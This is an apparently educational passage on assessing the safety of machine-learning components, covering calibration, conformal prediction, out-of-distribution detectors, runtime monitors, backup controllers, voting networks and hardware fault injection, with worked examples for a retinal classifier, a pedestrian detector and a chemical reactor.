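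A digital twin is a model of a particular plant that engineers update with the plant's measurements. As deposits build up in the reactor vessel, for example, the twin's estimate of heat transfer falls, and engineers can repeat the dangerous scenarios with the new value. A good match to daily measurements is evidence that the twin is accurate in normal operation, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate during a runaway reaction, because a well-run plant has almost no data from one. Engineers have to check that part of the model in other ways, such as small-scale laboratory experiments.

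Developers increasingly combine these kinds of testing. NVIDIA's Halos SAFE, a toolset for makers of self-driving cars, links simulations, hardware tests, road tests and monitoring of cars in service, according to Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?*. It is not a certification, and carmakers that use it must still show that their simulated results hold on the road.

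## Evaluating confidence scores, runtime monitors and backup systems

Testing and simulation never find every failure. The system's maker can limit the harm from the remaining failures by adding a runtime monitor that triggers a safe response when an output looks untrustworthy. The easiest warning sign to obtain is the network's confidence score, so the evaluator needs to know whether outputs with low scores are wrong more often.

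### Calibration

A classifier converts its scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each possible answer, and developers usually treat the largest as its confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition of perfect calibration:

$$\Pr\left(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\right) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 1$$

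Here $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $\hat{P}$ is its confidence in that answer, and $Y$ is the right answer. A perfectly calibrated network is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

To measure departures from this, the evaluator sorts $n$ labelled cases into bins $B_1$ to $B_M$ by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

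$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The table shows invented results for the retinal network.

| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap in percentage points | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 62% | 60% | 2 | 0.2 |
| 70–90% | 200 | 82% | 77% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 95% | 2 | 1.4 |
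| All | 1,000 | 90.5% | 87.9% | | 2.6 |

A network can be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident for one group of patients. Suppose it reads 1,000 photographs with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. The clinic's old camera took 900 of the 1,000 photographs, and the network is right on 828 of those (92%). A new camera took the other 100, and the network is right on only 72. Its calibration at this confidence is perfect overall, but it is wrong on the new camera's photographs almost three times as often as its confidence implies. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) describes a similar problem in brain scans, where a good overall figure can hide errors in one part of a tumour.

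Developers can often correct the average calibration error with little computation. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose that number using labelled cases that the network did not train on. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites a study of cervical smears in which this cut the ECE by 85–95% for every network tested. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that such methods help recent networks on familiar data but can make calibration worse under distribution shift. It also found these networks underconfident on familiar data, whereas *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes neural networks as more overconfident than the models they replaced. Evaluators therefore have to measure whether each network is overconfident or underconfident.

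Even perfect calibration may not help stop mistakes. A network that classifies 95% of photographs correctly and reports 95% confidence for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which 5% are wrong.

### Letting the network decline to answer

A network that is allowed to decline to answer can pass its doubtful cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the network answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are informative, also lowers risk. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

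In the table above, the retinal network makes 121 errors if it answers for all 1,000 photographs, a risk of 12.1%. With a confidence threshold of 70%, it answers for 900 and makes 81 errors, or 9.0%. With a threshold of 90%, it answers for 700 and makes 35 errors, or 5.0%, while specialists read the other 300. If every error had lower confidence than every correct answer, the network could make no errors at 87.9% coverage by declining those 121 photographs. The risk would stay at about 12.1% at any threshold if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

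The evaluator should study the 35 remaining errors, because the network made them with at least 90% confidence. If most of them have a confidence near 100%, no usable threshold will remove them. The evaluator should also choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the risk on another, since a threshold chosen because it happened to exclude the errors in one sample will look better than it is.

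### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. It works with any classifier and needs no access to the weights. In the split version, the evaluator keeps some labelled cases apart from training. With 500 such cases and a 5% error level, the procedure for the retinal network is as follows:

1. Run the network on each of the 500 photographs and record the score $s = 1 - \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A high score means that the right answer surprised the network.
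2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate $(500 + 1) \times 0.95 = 475.95$ and round up to 476. The threshold is the 476th smallest score.
4. For a new photograph, include every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.83, so an answer needs a probability of at least 0.17 to enter the set. For a new patient, the network gives "no damage" 0.55, "mild" 0.30, "moderate" 0.10 and the two severe grades a combined 0.05. The set contains "no damage" and "mild". Whenever a patient's set has more than one answer, the clinic might send the patient to a specialist.

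The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new case and the 500 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 501 cases is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The chance that it is among the 476 smallest is therefore 476/501, or just over 95%. The argument does not require the network to be accurate or calibrated, although a poor network produces larger sets.

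The 95% is an average over new cases and over possible calibration sets of 500 cases. For one particular calibration set, the true rate will usually be between 93% and 97%. A more serious problem is that the average covers all patients together. If 5% of patients have disease, the guarantee would still hold if the prediction sets contained the right answer for 98% of healthy patients and only 38% of diseased ones. The clinic can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis, but this requires enough calibration cases of each.

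The guarantee also doesn't cover the cases on which the clinic acts automatically. If 80% of the sets contain a single answer and all the mistakes are among them, 6.25% of the single answers are wrong. An error level of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 calibration cases, because with fewer, the set has to include every possible answer.

The guarantee no longer holds if new cases differ from the calibration cases, for example because of a new camera, a different mix of patients or gradual drift after release. It also doesn't hold if the network has already trained on the calibration photographs. Successive readings from the reactor depend on one another, so they are not exchangeable and the basic method doesn't apply to them.

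### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A more direct way to notice a new camera is to check whether each input resembles the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, distinguishes several kinds of unfamiliar input: objects of a category absent from training, changes in image quality or weather, and known objects with new attributes, such as people in winter clothes seen by a detector trained on summer images.

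The simplest detectors look only at the input, for example by comparing an image's brightness with the range in the training set. Confidence-based detectors flag inputs for which the network is unsure. Feature-based detectors look inside the network, usually at the outputs $h(x)$ of the layer before the last, and measure how far they are from those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

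$$d(x) = \min_{c}\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\bigl(h(x)-\mu_c\bigr)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of $h$ over the training examples of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the outputs vary within a class. A deviation from $\mu_c$ therefore counts for less in directions where the training examples vary a lot.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the curve of true against false positive rates. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other common measure, FPR95, is the false-positive rate when the detector catches 95% of positives, but benchmarks differ in which inputs count as positives. Most image benchmarks use familiar images as the positives. They set the threshold to accept 95% of those, and the false positives are unfamiliar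 images that the detector also accepts. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning systems, sets the threshold to catch 95% of anomalies, so its false positives are normal inputs flagged as anomalies. It also measures the delay before an alarm, which matters for the reactor.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) show in *ICONIC-444* why AUROC alone can mislead. They photographed 3.1 million objects in an industrial sorting machine and tested 22 detectors on networks that sort food. One detector had an AUROC of 0.94 for non-food objects such as glass and stones. It accepted 32% of these objects when its threshold was set to accept 95% of the right food, and 57% when it was set to accept 99%. The networks were well calibrated on familiar food, with an ECE of 0.44% to 4.75%, but the basic confidence detector accepted 62% of unfamiliar images on average. The best detector,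 which compares patterns of activity in several layers with those seen in training, accepted 14%, but it accepted 58% of cigarette butts on a network that sorts almonds.

Results on other recent benchmarks are worse. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 mislabelled images from a standard test set that show nothing from the set's 1,000 categories. Across eight classifiers and 21 detectors, the best combination wrongly accepted 64% of them. Networks that match images to words did better when a language model supplied names of similar objects outside the categories, but the best still accepted 51%. Given the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, it accepted only 6%, so it could reject most of these objects if somebody had anticipated them. The images are unusually hard, since human labellers had already got them wrong. With the same classifier on both benchmarks,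 the best detector accepted 65% of these images but only 17% of those in an older benchmark.

*MOOD* (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar data in 264 settings where networks predict the properties of materials. Every detector that had no labelled examples of such data had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scoring rules cannot fully solve out-of-distribution detection, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its internal outputs for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.54. Larger networks learned more of the missing features, but slowly. Training on examples of unfamiliar images helped with similar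 ones but made a network less accurate on ordinary images taken under changed conditions. This is a strong argument against relying on a detector to catch any possible novelty, but a weaker one against checks for known changes, such as a replaced camera, because the maker can collect examples of them.

Benchmarks for object detectors can also leave out the objects a detector misses. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) uses a standard benchmark, partly made up of driving scenes, that evaluates only objects the network has detected with enough confidence. If the pedestrian detector misses someone in an unusual costume, there is no detection to evaluate, so the benchmark doesn't count the error.

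### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A network can process an unfamiliar input correctly and still make errors on familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which brightening the images by a factor of two reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard four correct answers for each error it caught.

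Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed new categories, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

The share of errors that a detector of new objects misses also depends on how common those objects are. Suppose 1% of the objects a network processes are new, so it always gets them wrong, and it gets 5% of the familiar ones wrong. A perfect detector of new objects would then miss about 83% of the errors. Guérin and colleagues recommend scoring monitors by the errors they catch, which requires no extra data if the test cases are already labelled.

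### What a monitor does for the whole system

If a detector fails in 10 of 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, a monitor that catches 90% of failures misses one. If the monitor also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 990 encounters, the car makes about 50 needless stops, and fewer than one alarm in six is real. That share falls as the detector improves. If the detector failed only once in 1,000 encounters, the same monitor would cause about 55 needless stops for every failure it caught.

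These figures also assume that each alarm comes early enough. If three of the nine come too late for the car to brake, the monitor leaves four failures instead of one. Nine catches out of ten are also little evidence, because by the same reasoning as for failure probabilities, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the monitor catches more than about 61% of failures. Adding artificial fog or noise produces more failures to test on, but a monitor may catch those more easily than the failures that occur in use.

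Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured such trade-offs for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. They tried three monitors. The first checked that the aircraft's position and angle were within the operational design domain. The second checked four properties of the image, including brightness, and the third compared the network's late-layer outputs with those from correct detections in training. The figures in the table are shares of all images. The last column shows what rejecting the same number of images at random would achieve.

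| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors left | Correct results rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Network outputs | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Most of the halving in errors comes from rejecting 41% of all images. Only the monitor of the network's outputs did much better than chance. The position check may still be worth having, since nobody has shown that the network is safe outside its domain, even where its outputs are correct.

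The results changed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With the mildest noise, the image-property monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting almost every image. The monitor of the network's outputs caught about an eighth of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that current monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different kind of monitor, which would discard an output, however confident, if the internal features that the network normally relies on were absent.

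### The price of a safe response

For the retinal network, the safe response is to ask a specialist to read the photograph. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the specialist's time, so the clinic can tolerate a fairly high rate of them. The number of specialists limits that rate, and specialists who have to hurry through a long queue will make more mistakes.

A needless stop can hurt someone. If one in 50 needless stops led to a rear-end collision, the monitor in the example above would cause one crash for every nine missed pedestrians it caught. Slowing down gently is less dangerous but protects less, and handing control to the driver works only if the driver has time to assess the scene. The maker could have the car slow down for a doubtful image and brake hard only when radar also detects an obstacle.

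The reactor's safe response might be to stop the feed and cool the vessel, which can ruin a batch. Its controller makes a decision every five seconds, so even a tiny false-alarm rate is too high. A rate of 5% would mean 864 false alarms a day, and limiting them to one a year would require a rate of about one in 6 million decisions. Requiring several warnings in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response while the reaction heats up.

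### A verified backup controller

The reactor has an advantage over the car because engineers can write a simple controller that keeps the reactor safe without a neural network. Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a deep network.

In a simplex architecture, the network runs the process while it is safe to do so, and a simple backup takes over when necessary. Engineers first use the reachability methods described earlier to prove from which states the backup can always keep the reactor within its limits. At every control step, a switch checks whether the reactor would still be in one of those states after one more step, even if the network gave the worst command it could. If not, the backup takes over.

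Suppose the reactor must stay below 200 °C and the backup can guarantee this from any temperature up to 185 °C. The network can raise the temperature by at most 2 °C in one step, and the sensor may read 1 °C low, so the switch must act at a reading of 182 °C. A real switch would also need to track the build-up of unreacted material.

Safety then depends on the backup, the switch, the sensors, the valve and the model of the plant, not on whether the network is right. A fault in a shared temperature sensor would make both controllers fail, so the switch and the backup need their own sensors. The network's quality still affects how often the backup has to act. If the network brings the reactor to the switching point once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails on one takeover in 10,000, a dangerous failure occurs once in 10 million hours. The two rates can be multiplied only because the second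 is the backup's failure rate on takeovers that the network causes, rather than a rate measured from calm starting states.

The evaluator can test those two numbers separately, which is much easier than running the reactor for millions of hours. About 30,000 simulated takeovers without a failure would support the backup's figure, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Cautious assumptions move the switching point further from the real danger, so the backup takes over more often and the reactor produces less.

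### Several networks that vote

A maker may instead run several networks for the pedestrian detector and combine their answers. The idea comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system takes a majority vote. If the programs failed independently, two programs that each failed once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million demands.

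Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that independently written programs do not fail independently. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts the explanation that Eckhardt and Lee had offered a year earlier, that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly developed version fails on demand $x$. Then, for a random demand,

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \bigl(E[\theta]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

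The first term is the result of multiplying the networks' failure rates, and the variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Suppose 1% of encounters are hard, each network fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on any others. Each network then fails once in 1,000 encounters, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as multiplication predicts. Networks that learned from the same images may fail together even more often, because they can share gaps in their training data. Several versions can still be worth having, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Hatton that found useful gains even when failures were not independent.

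Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, proposed two metrics that measure how errors overlap. Let $O(x)$ be all the objects in image $x$, including any that a network reported by mistake, and $E_i(x)$ the ones that network $i$ got wrong. For $|S|$ images,

$$\text{coverage} = 1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x}\frac{\left|\bigcap_i E_i(x)\right|}{|O(x)|}, \qquad \text{certainty} = 1-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x}\frac{\left|\bigcup_i E_i(x)\right|}{|O(x)|}$$

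Coverage here is the share of objects that at least one network got right, and certainty is the share that all of them got right. The reliability of any voting rule lies between the two. Nagao and Machida tested five different networks on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. They also tested one network with up to five cameras on the same car.

| Versions | Different networks: coverage | Different networks: certainty | Different cameras: coverage | Different cameras: certainty |
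|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.867 | 0.739 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.903 | 0.687 |

The results also show that the networks' errors were far from independent. YOLOv8n and RT-DETR were both wrong on 9.6% of objects, and at least one was wrong on 27.5%. Their individual error rates therefore add up to about 37%, so if their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on at most 3.4% of objects. Similar networks shared more errors. A pair from the YOLO family reached a coverage of only 0.855, while the best pair, which combined different designs, reached 0.929.

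A perfect voting rule could achieve a coverage of at most 0.956, and real rules do much worse. Accepting objects that at least half of the networks detected gave a mean average precision of 0.609 with four networks and 0.559 with five. The best single network scored 0.588, so adding the fifth network made the vote worse than using that network alone. Accepting an object that any network detects would suit a pedestrian detector better if misses matter most, but the car would then receive every network's false alarms. All the images came from one simulated town, and the metrics count objects in single images, not encounters.

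An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by running all the versions on the same demands and counting how often the combined system fails. To support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 conflicts, the voting system must handle 2,995 conflicts without a failure, the same number as a single network. Likewise, the maker of a system that pairs a camera with radar has to count how often both fail together in heavy rain, which may affect both.

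## Measuring the effect of hardware faults

Networks that run on the same chip can also fail together when the chip fails. The methods described so far mostly assume that the hardware calculates correctly. Fault injection deliberately corrupts the hardware, or a model of the hardware, to measure how often a fault makes the network's output wrong. Combining this measurement with the rate at which faults occur gives a failure rate.

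### Flipped bits and stuck bits

Neutrons from cosmic rays constantly pass through every chip. Occasionally one releases enough charge in a memory cell or circuit to flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This doesn't damage the chip, and the network usually keeps running without an alarm because the chip computes with the corrupted number as it would with any other. If the output is then wrong, engineers call this silent data corruption. Other flips crash the program, which is easier to notice, and many have no effect on the output.

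Radiation is one cause of hardware faults. *Resilience of deep learning applications* (Bolchini, Cassano and Miele, 2024) also lists ageing and too low a supply voltage.

A temporary fault lasts until the chip writes a new value to the affected location. The chip overwrites a neuron's output when it processes the next image, so a flipped bit there affects one camera frame. A weight stays in memory while the network runs, so a flipped bit in a weight affects every frame until the car reloads the network.

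A permanent fault is physical damage, such as a memory bit that always reads 1 whatever the chip writes there. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2022) points out that one processing unit calculates many neurons, so damage to that unit can corrupt them all. Reloading the weights does not repair the damage, but a self-test that runs the model on a known image at every start may reveal it.

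### One weight, bit by bit

A common format stores each weight in 32 bits. Bit 31 gives the sign $s$, bits 30 to 23 the exponent $E$, and bits 22 to 0 the fraction $M$:

$$w = (-1)^{s} \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1+\frac{M}{2^{23}}\right)$$

The weight 0.5 has $s = 0$, $E = 126$ and $M = 0$. The table shows what happens when one of its bits flips.

| Flipped bit | Part of the number | New weight |
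|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| 22 | Highest bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| 23 | Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| 29 | Second-highest bit of the exponent | 0.00000000000000000003 |
| 30 | Highest bit of the exponent | 170,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 31 | Sign | −0.5 |

Flipping bit 0 changes a weight far too little to matter. Flipping bit 29 reduces the weight to almost zero, which a network with millions of other weights can usually tolerate. Flipping bit 30 can make the weight so large that it overwhelms every other value in the layers that follow.

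Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*, measured the effect of flipping single bits in the parameters of a network that labels every pixel of a driving scene. Flips in the fraction bits caused a negligible number of errors, while a flip in bit 30 changed the labels of 35% of pixels on average. More than 99.9% of the parameters were between −2 and 2, where bit 30 is always 0, so flipping it almost always makes the parameter enormous. Replacing ReLU, which has no upper limit, with functions whose output stays between 0 and 1 reduced the share of changed pixels to 15–18%.

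Compressing the network had mixed effects. Removing about 99% of the ReLU network's parameters increased the pixels changed by the average flip from 4.2% to 6.2%, but left far fewer bits for a particle to hit. Storing weights as 8-bit integers helped more clearly, since an integer has no exponent and a flip can change it by at most about half its range. Only the biases (constants that the network adds to its sums) remained sensitive, and they still took up 32 bits each.

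### Where to inject the faults

*A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods* (Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods into fault injection, analytical estimates and hybrids of the two. Most studies use fault injection. The ratings in the table are from Ruospo and colleagues.

| Place of injection | Realism | Cost | Time per fault | Control over the fault | What the evaluator needs |
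|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Low | Low | Short | High | The network and its weights |
| Circuit simulation | Medium to high | Low | Long | High | The chip's design |
| The running device | Low to medium | Medium to high | Short to medium | Medium | The device or a programmable substitute |
| Particle beam | Very high | High | Short | Low | The finished device and time at a beam facility |

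Engineers can use a software fault injector before they choose a chip. The tool in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) picks random positions to corrupt among the weights or neuron outputs, and can choose larger layers more often. But software injectors cannot directly corrupt parts of the chip that have no counterpart in the program.

Those parts can be among the most sensitive. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) simulated the circuits of a small commercial chip for running neural networks. They injected more than 2 million faults for each of three networks. Faults in the blocks that direct the flow of data and decode the weights were generally the most likely to cause a wrong output. Such simulations are slow, and Ruospo and colleagues cite one that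 took about 25 minutes to run a seven-layer network once.

In a beam test, the real chip runs the network while neutrons strike it. The beam in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, compared with 13 per hour at sea level. Each network ran for at least 24 hours, equivalent to about 2.7 million years of natural exposure. Engineers express the result in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours:

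$$\mathrm{FIT} = \frac{\text{errors observed}}{\text{neutrons per cm}^2} \times 13 \times 10^{9}$$

If a chip gave 50 wrong outputs in those 24 hours, its error rate at sea level would be about 2.1 FIT, plus or minus 28% from chance alone. Beam time is scarce, so counts are often small. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) reports wide error bars after more than 15 hours of beam time on one graphics processor, and suggests testing several processors at once.

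Beam tests also reveal little about where each particle struck. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) therefore simulates faults in the circuits of an 8-bit chip to trace how they spread and identify where protection would help most.

Analytical methods estimate a model's sensitivity to faults without injecting any. Some use the calculations from training to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the output. These methods are fast, but they usually rank neurons or weights by importance instead of giving a failure rate, and they often don't account for the chip the model runs on.

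Hybrid methods use an analytical estimate to reduce the number of fault injections. Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, studied chips that plan a robot's movements by checking stored paths for obstacles. They calculated how much of the surface of the robot's path each flipped bit would hide from that check. Using this estimate, they needed 23,000 times fewer injections than testing every possible fault would have required.

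The method can greatly change the result. *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages* (Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues, 2026) assessed one type of matrix-multiplication circuit in four ways. The figures are for 32-bit floating-point numbers.

| Method | Faults that changed the circuit's output | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit simulation | 64% | 1.7 seconds |
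| Emulation on programmable hardware | 5% | 0.9 seconds |
| Simplified structural simulation | 87% | 0.05 seconds |
| High-level graph model | 33% | under 0.00005 seconds |

The study links the gap between circuit simulation and emulation to the number of registers in each description of the circuit. A percentage from either method is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which faults it includes. Multiplying it by a raw fault rate for a different set of registers would give a meaningless failure rate.

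### How many faults to inject

A network with 2 million 32-bit weights has 64 million bits, too many to flip one at a time and test on thousands of images. Statistical fault injection tests a random sample instead. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues give the usual formula for its size:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p(1-p)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible faults, $e$ is the margin of error, $t$ depends on the confidence level, and $p$ is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. Since $p$ is unknown, evaluators usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence, $e$ is 0.01 and $t$ is 2.576:

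$$n = \frac{64{,}000{,}000}{1 + 0.0001 \times \dfrac{63{,}999{,}999}{6.636 \times 0.25}} \approx 16{,}600$$

Once the number of possible faults is large, it hardly affects the sample size needed, so a network ten times the size would need practically the same number of injections. In a circuit simulation that took 25 minutes per run, 16,600 injections would take 288 days on one computer.

A margin of 1 percentage point is of little use if only 0.1% of flips are dangerous. The sample would contain about 17 dangerous flips, and the margin of error at 99% confidence would be about 0.06 percentage points, more than half the estimate. Narrowing it to a tenth of the estimate would take about 660,000 injections.

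The formula also accounts only for which faults are chosen, not which images. In beam tests of two image classifiers, Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues found that faults changed the answer 7.8 times as often for batches of 32 images classified with little confidence as for random batches of the same size. In their software tests, about half the faults changed the answer for the images classified with the least confidence, compared with about 1.5% for those classified with the most.

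They conclude that random selection can severely underestimate vulnerability. That is a fair criticism of a batch of 32 images, which may contain hardly any difficult ones. But a large random sample from the operational profile would still give the right average, so an evaluator who needs a failure rate should not replace it with a batch of only difficult images. Testing each of the 50,000 images in their dataset for an hour would take 5.7 years of beam time, so most of the data for that average has to come from software fault injection.

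### TreeFI

Flipping the same bit can be harmless for one value and disastrous for another. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use this to reduce the number of injections. Their September 2026 method works on either weights or neuron outputs:

1. Count how often each value occurs in each layer when there are no faults.
2. For each layer and bit position, divide the values into intervals in which flipping the bit changes the value by a similar amount. A regression tree, a simple model that splits a range where a quantity changes sharply, chooses the boundaries.
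3. Give each interval $k$ a risk score $r_k$ from 0 to 1, which rises with the average size of the change.
4. Share out the injections in proportion to $W_k\sqrt{r_k(1-r_k)}$, where $W_k$ is the share of values in the interval.
5. Inject the faults, record how often the network's top answer changes in each interval, and average the results using the weights $W_k$.

Suppose 90% of values fall in an interval with a risk score of 0.01 and the other 10% in one with a score of 0.5. The second interval gets 36% of the injections because its results are harder to predict. The last step corrects for this oversampling, much as importance sampling corrects for testing dangerous encounters too often.

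Bires and colleagues tested two small image classifiers, ResNet8 and RepVGG-A0, on CIFAR-10 images and three sizes of the transformer DeiT on larger photographs. The table compares how many fault injections into neuron outputs their method and an earlier statistical method need for a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence for each layer and bit.

| Network | Earlier method | TreeFI | Reduction |
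|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 740,354 | 34,934 | 21 times |
| RepVGG-A0 | 1,812,919 | 103,552 | 18 times |
| DeiT-Tiny | 1,664,695 | 34,816 | 48 times |
| DeiT-Small | 1,749,489 | 24,254 | 72 times |
| DeiT-Base | 1,781,928 | 26,970 | 66 times |

On ResNet8, this cut the running time from 7 hours 13 minutes to 28 minutes. For faults in weights, the average reduction was 11-fold, in tests that covered all of ResNet8 but only some layers of RepVGG-A0 and DeiT-Tiny.

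ResNet8 was small enough for an exhaustive test of 9.4 million injections in neuron outputs. TreeFI's estimates were within the 1-point target and closer to the exhaustive results than the earlier method's. This is good evidence, but only for one small network. The saving also depends on the risk scores, and 28 of the 88 settings tried on ResNet8 missed the target for at least one layer and bit. All the settings with a gradual risk score met it, including the one in the table. An exhaustive test would expose a bad setting, but it isn't feasible on a larger network.

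TreeFI speeds up software fault injection but does not make it more realistic. Bires and colleagues have tested it only with single bit flips in 32-bit numbers, and not yet with the 8-bit formats that many small devices use.

### From harmful flips to a failure rate

To turn the share of harmful flips into a failure rate, Shah and colleagues add up the contributions of the chip's components:

$$\mathrm{FIT} = \sum_i S_i \times q_i \times \mathrm{FIT}_{\text{raw}}$$

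Here $S_i$ is the size of component $i$ in megabits, $q_i$ is the probability that a fault in it causes a failure, and $\mathrm{FIT}_{\text{raw}}$ is the rate of flips per megabit. This rate depends on the chip technology, the surroundings and the altitude.

Suppose the pedestrian detector has 64 megabits of weights, the raw rate is 500 FIT per megabit, and 0.1% of flips cause a dangerous output (all invented figures). The memory then suffers 32,000 flips per billion hours, or one every 3.6 years of continuous running, and

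$$64 \times 500 \times 0.001 = 32\ \mathrm{FIT}$$

A million such cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have about 12 of these failures a year. Tyagi and colleagues give 10 FIT as the limit for a car's whole chipset at the strictest automotive safety level, and the failure rate from the weights alone is more than three times that. If the 0.1% came from 16,600 injections, the rate could be from about 12 to 52 FIT, which is above the limit even at the lower end.

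The 0.1% also has to include flips that cause a miss at any time before the car reloads its weights. If the evaluator tested each flip on only one image, some flips that were harmless for that image would cause a miss later in the drive, and the true rate would be higher than 32 FIT.

### Protecting memory and logic

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each group of data bits, which typically lets the chip find and correct one flipped bit in the group. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) cites an estimate that error correction reduces the error rate of on-chip memory 1,000-fold, which would lower the rate for the detector's weights from 32 FIT to 0.032 FIT.

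The whole chip improves much less, because such codes do not cover every circuit that moves or processes data. Suppose the detector's chip also has 1 megabit of unprotected registers with the same raw rate, and 2% of flips there are dangerous. The registers contribute 10 FIT, so protecting the memory lowers the total from 42 FIT to just over 10. Almost all the remaining risk then comes from circuits that a test of flipped weights does not cover.

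A single parity bit per group takes less memory than an error-correcting code. It can detect one flipped bit but not correct it, so in the calculation in *A Survey of fault models and fault tolerance methods* (2022), parity removes silent errors but leaves detected ones. The car can reload weights from a stored copy, so parity may be enough for them if the car has a safe response for when the detector is unavailable.

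Shah and colleagues calculate that error correction for all the relevant memory would raise the cost of one robot chip from $59.90 to $70.00. Protecting only the bits most likely to cause a collision would raise it to $63.60 and still meet the SIL 3 limit.

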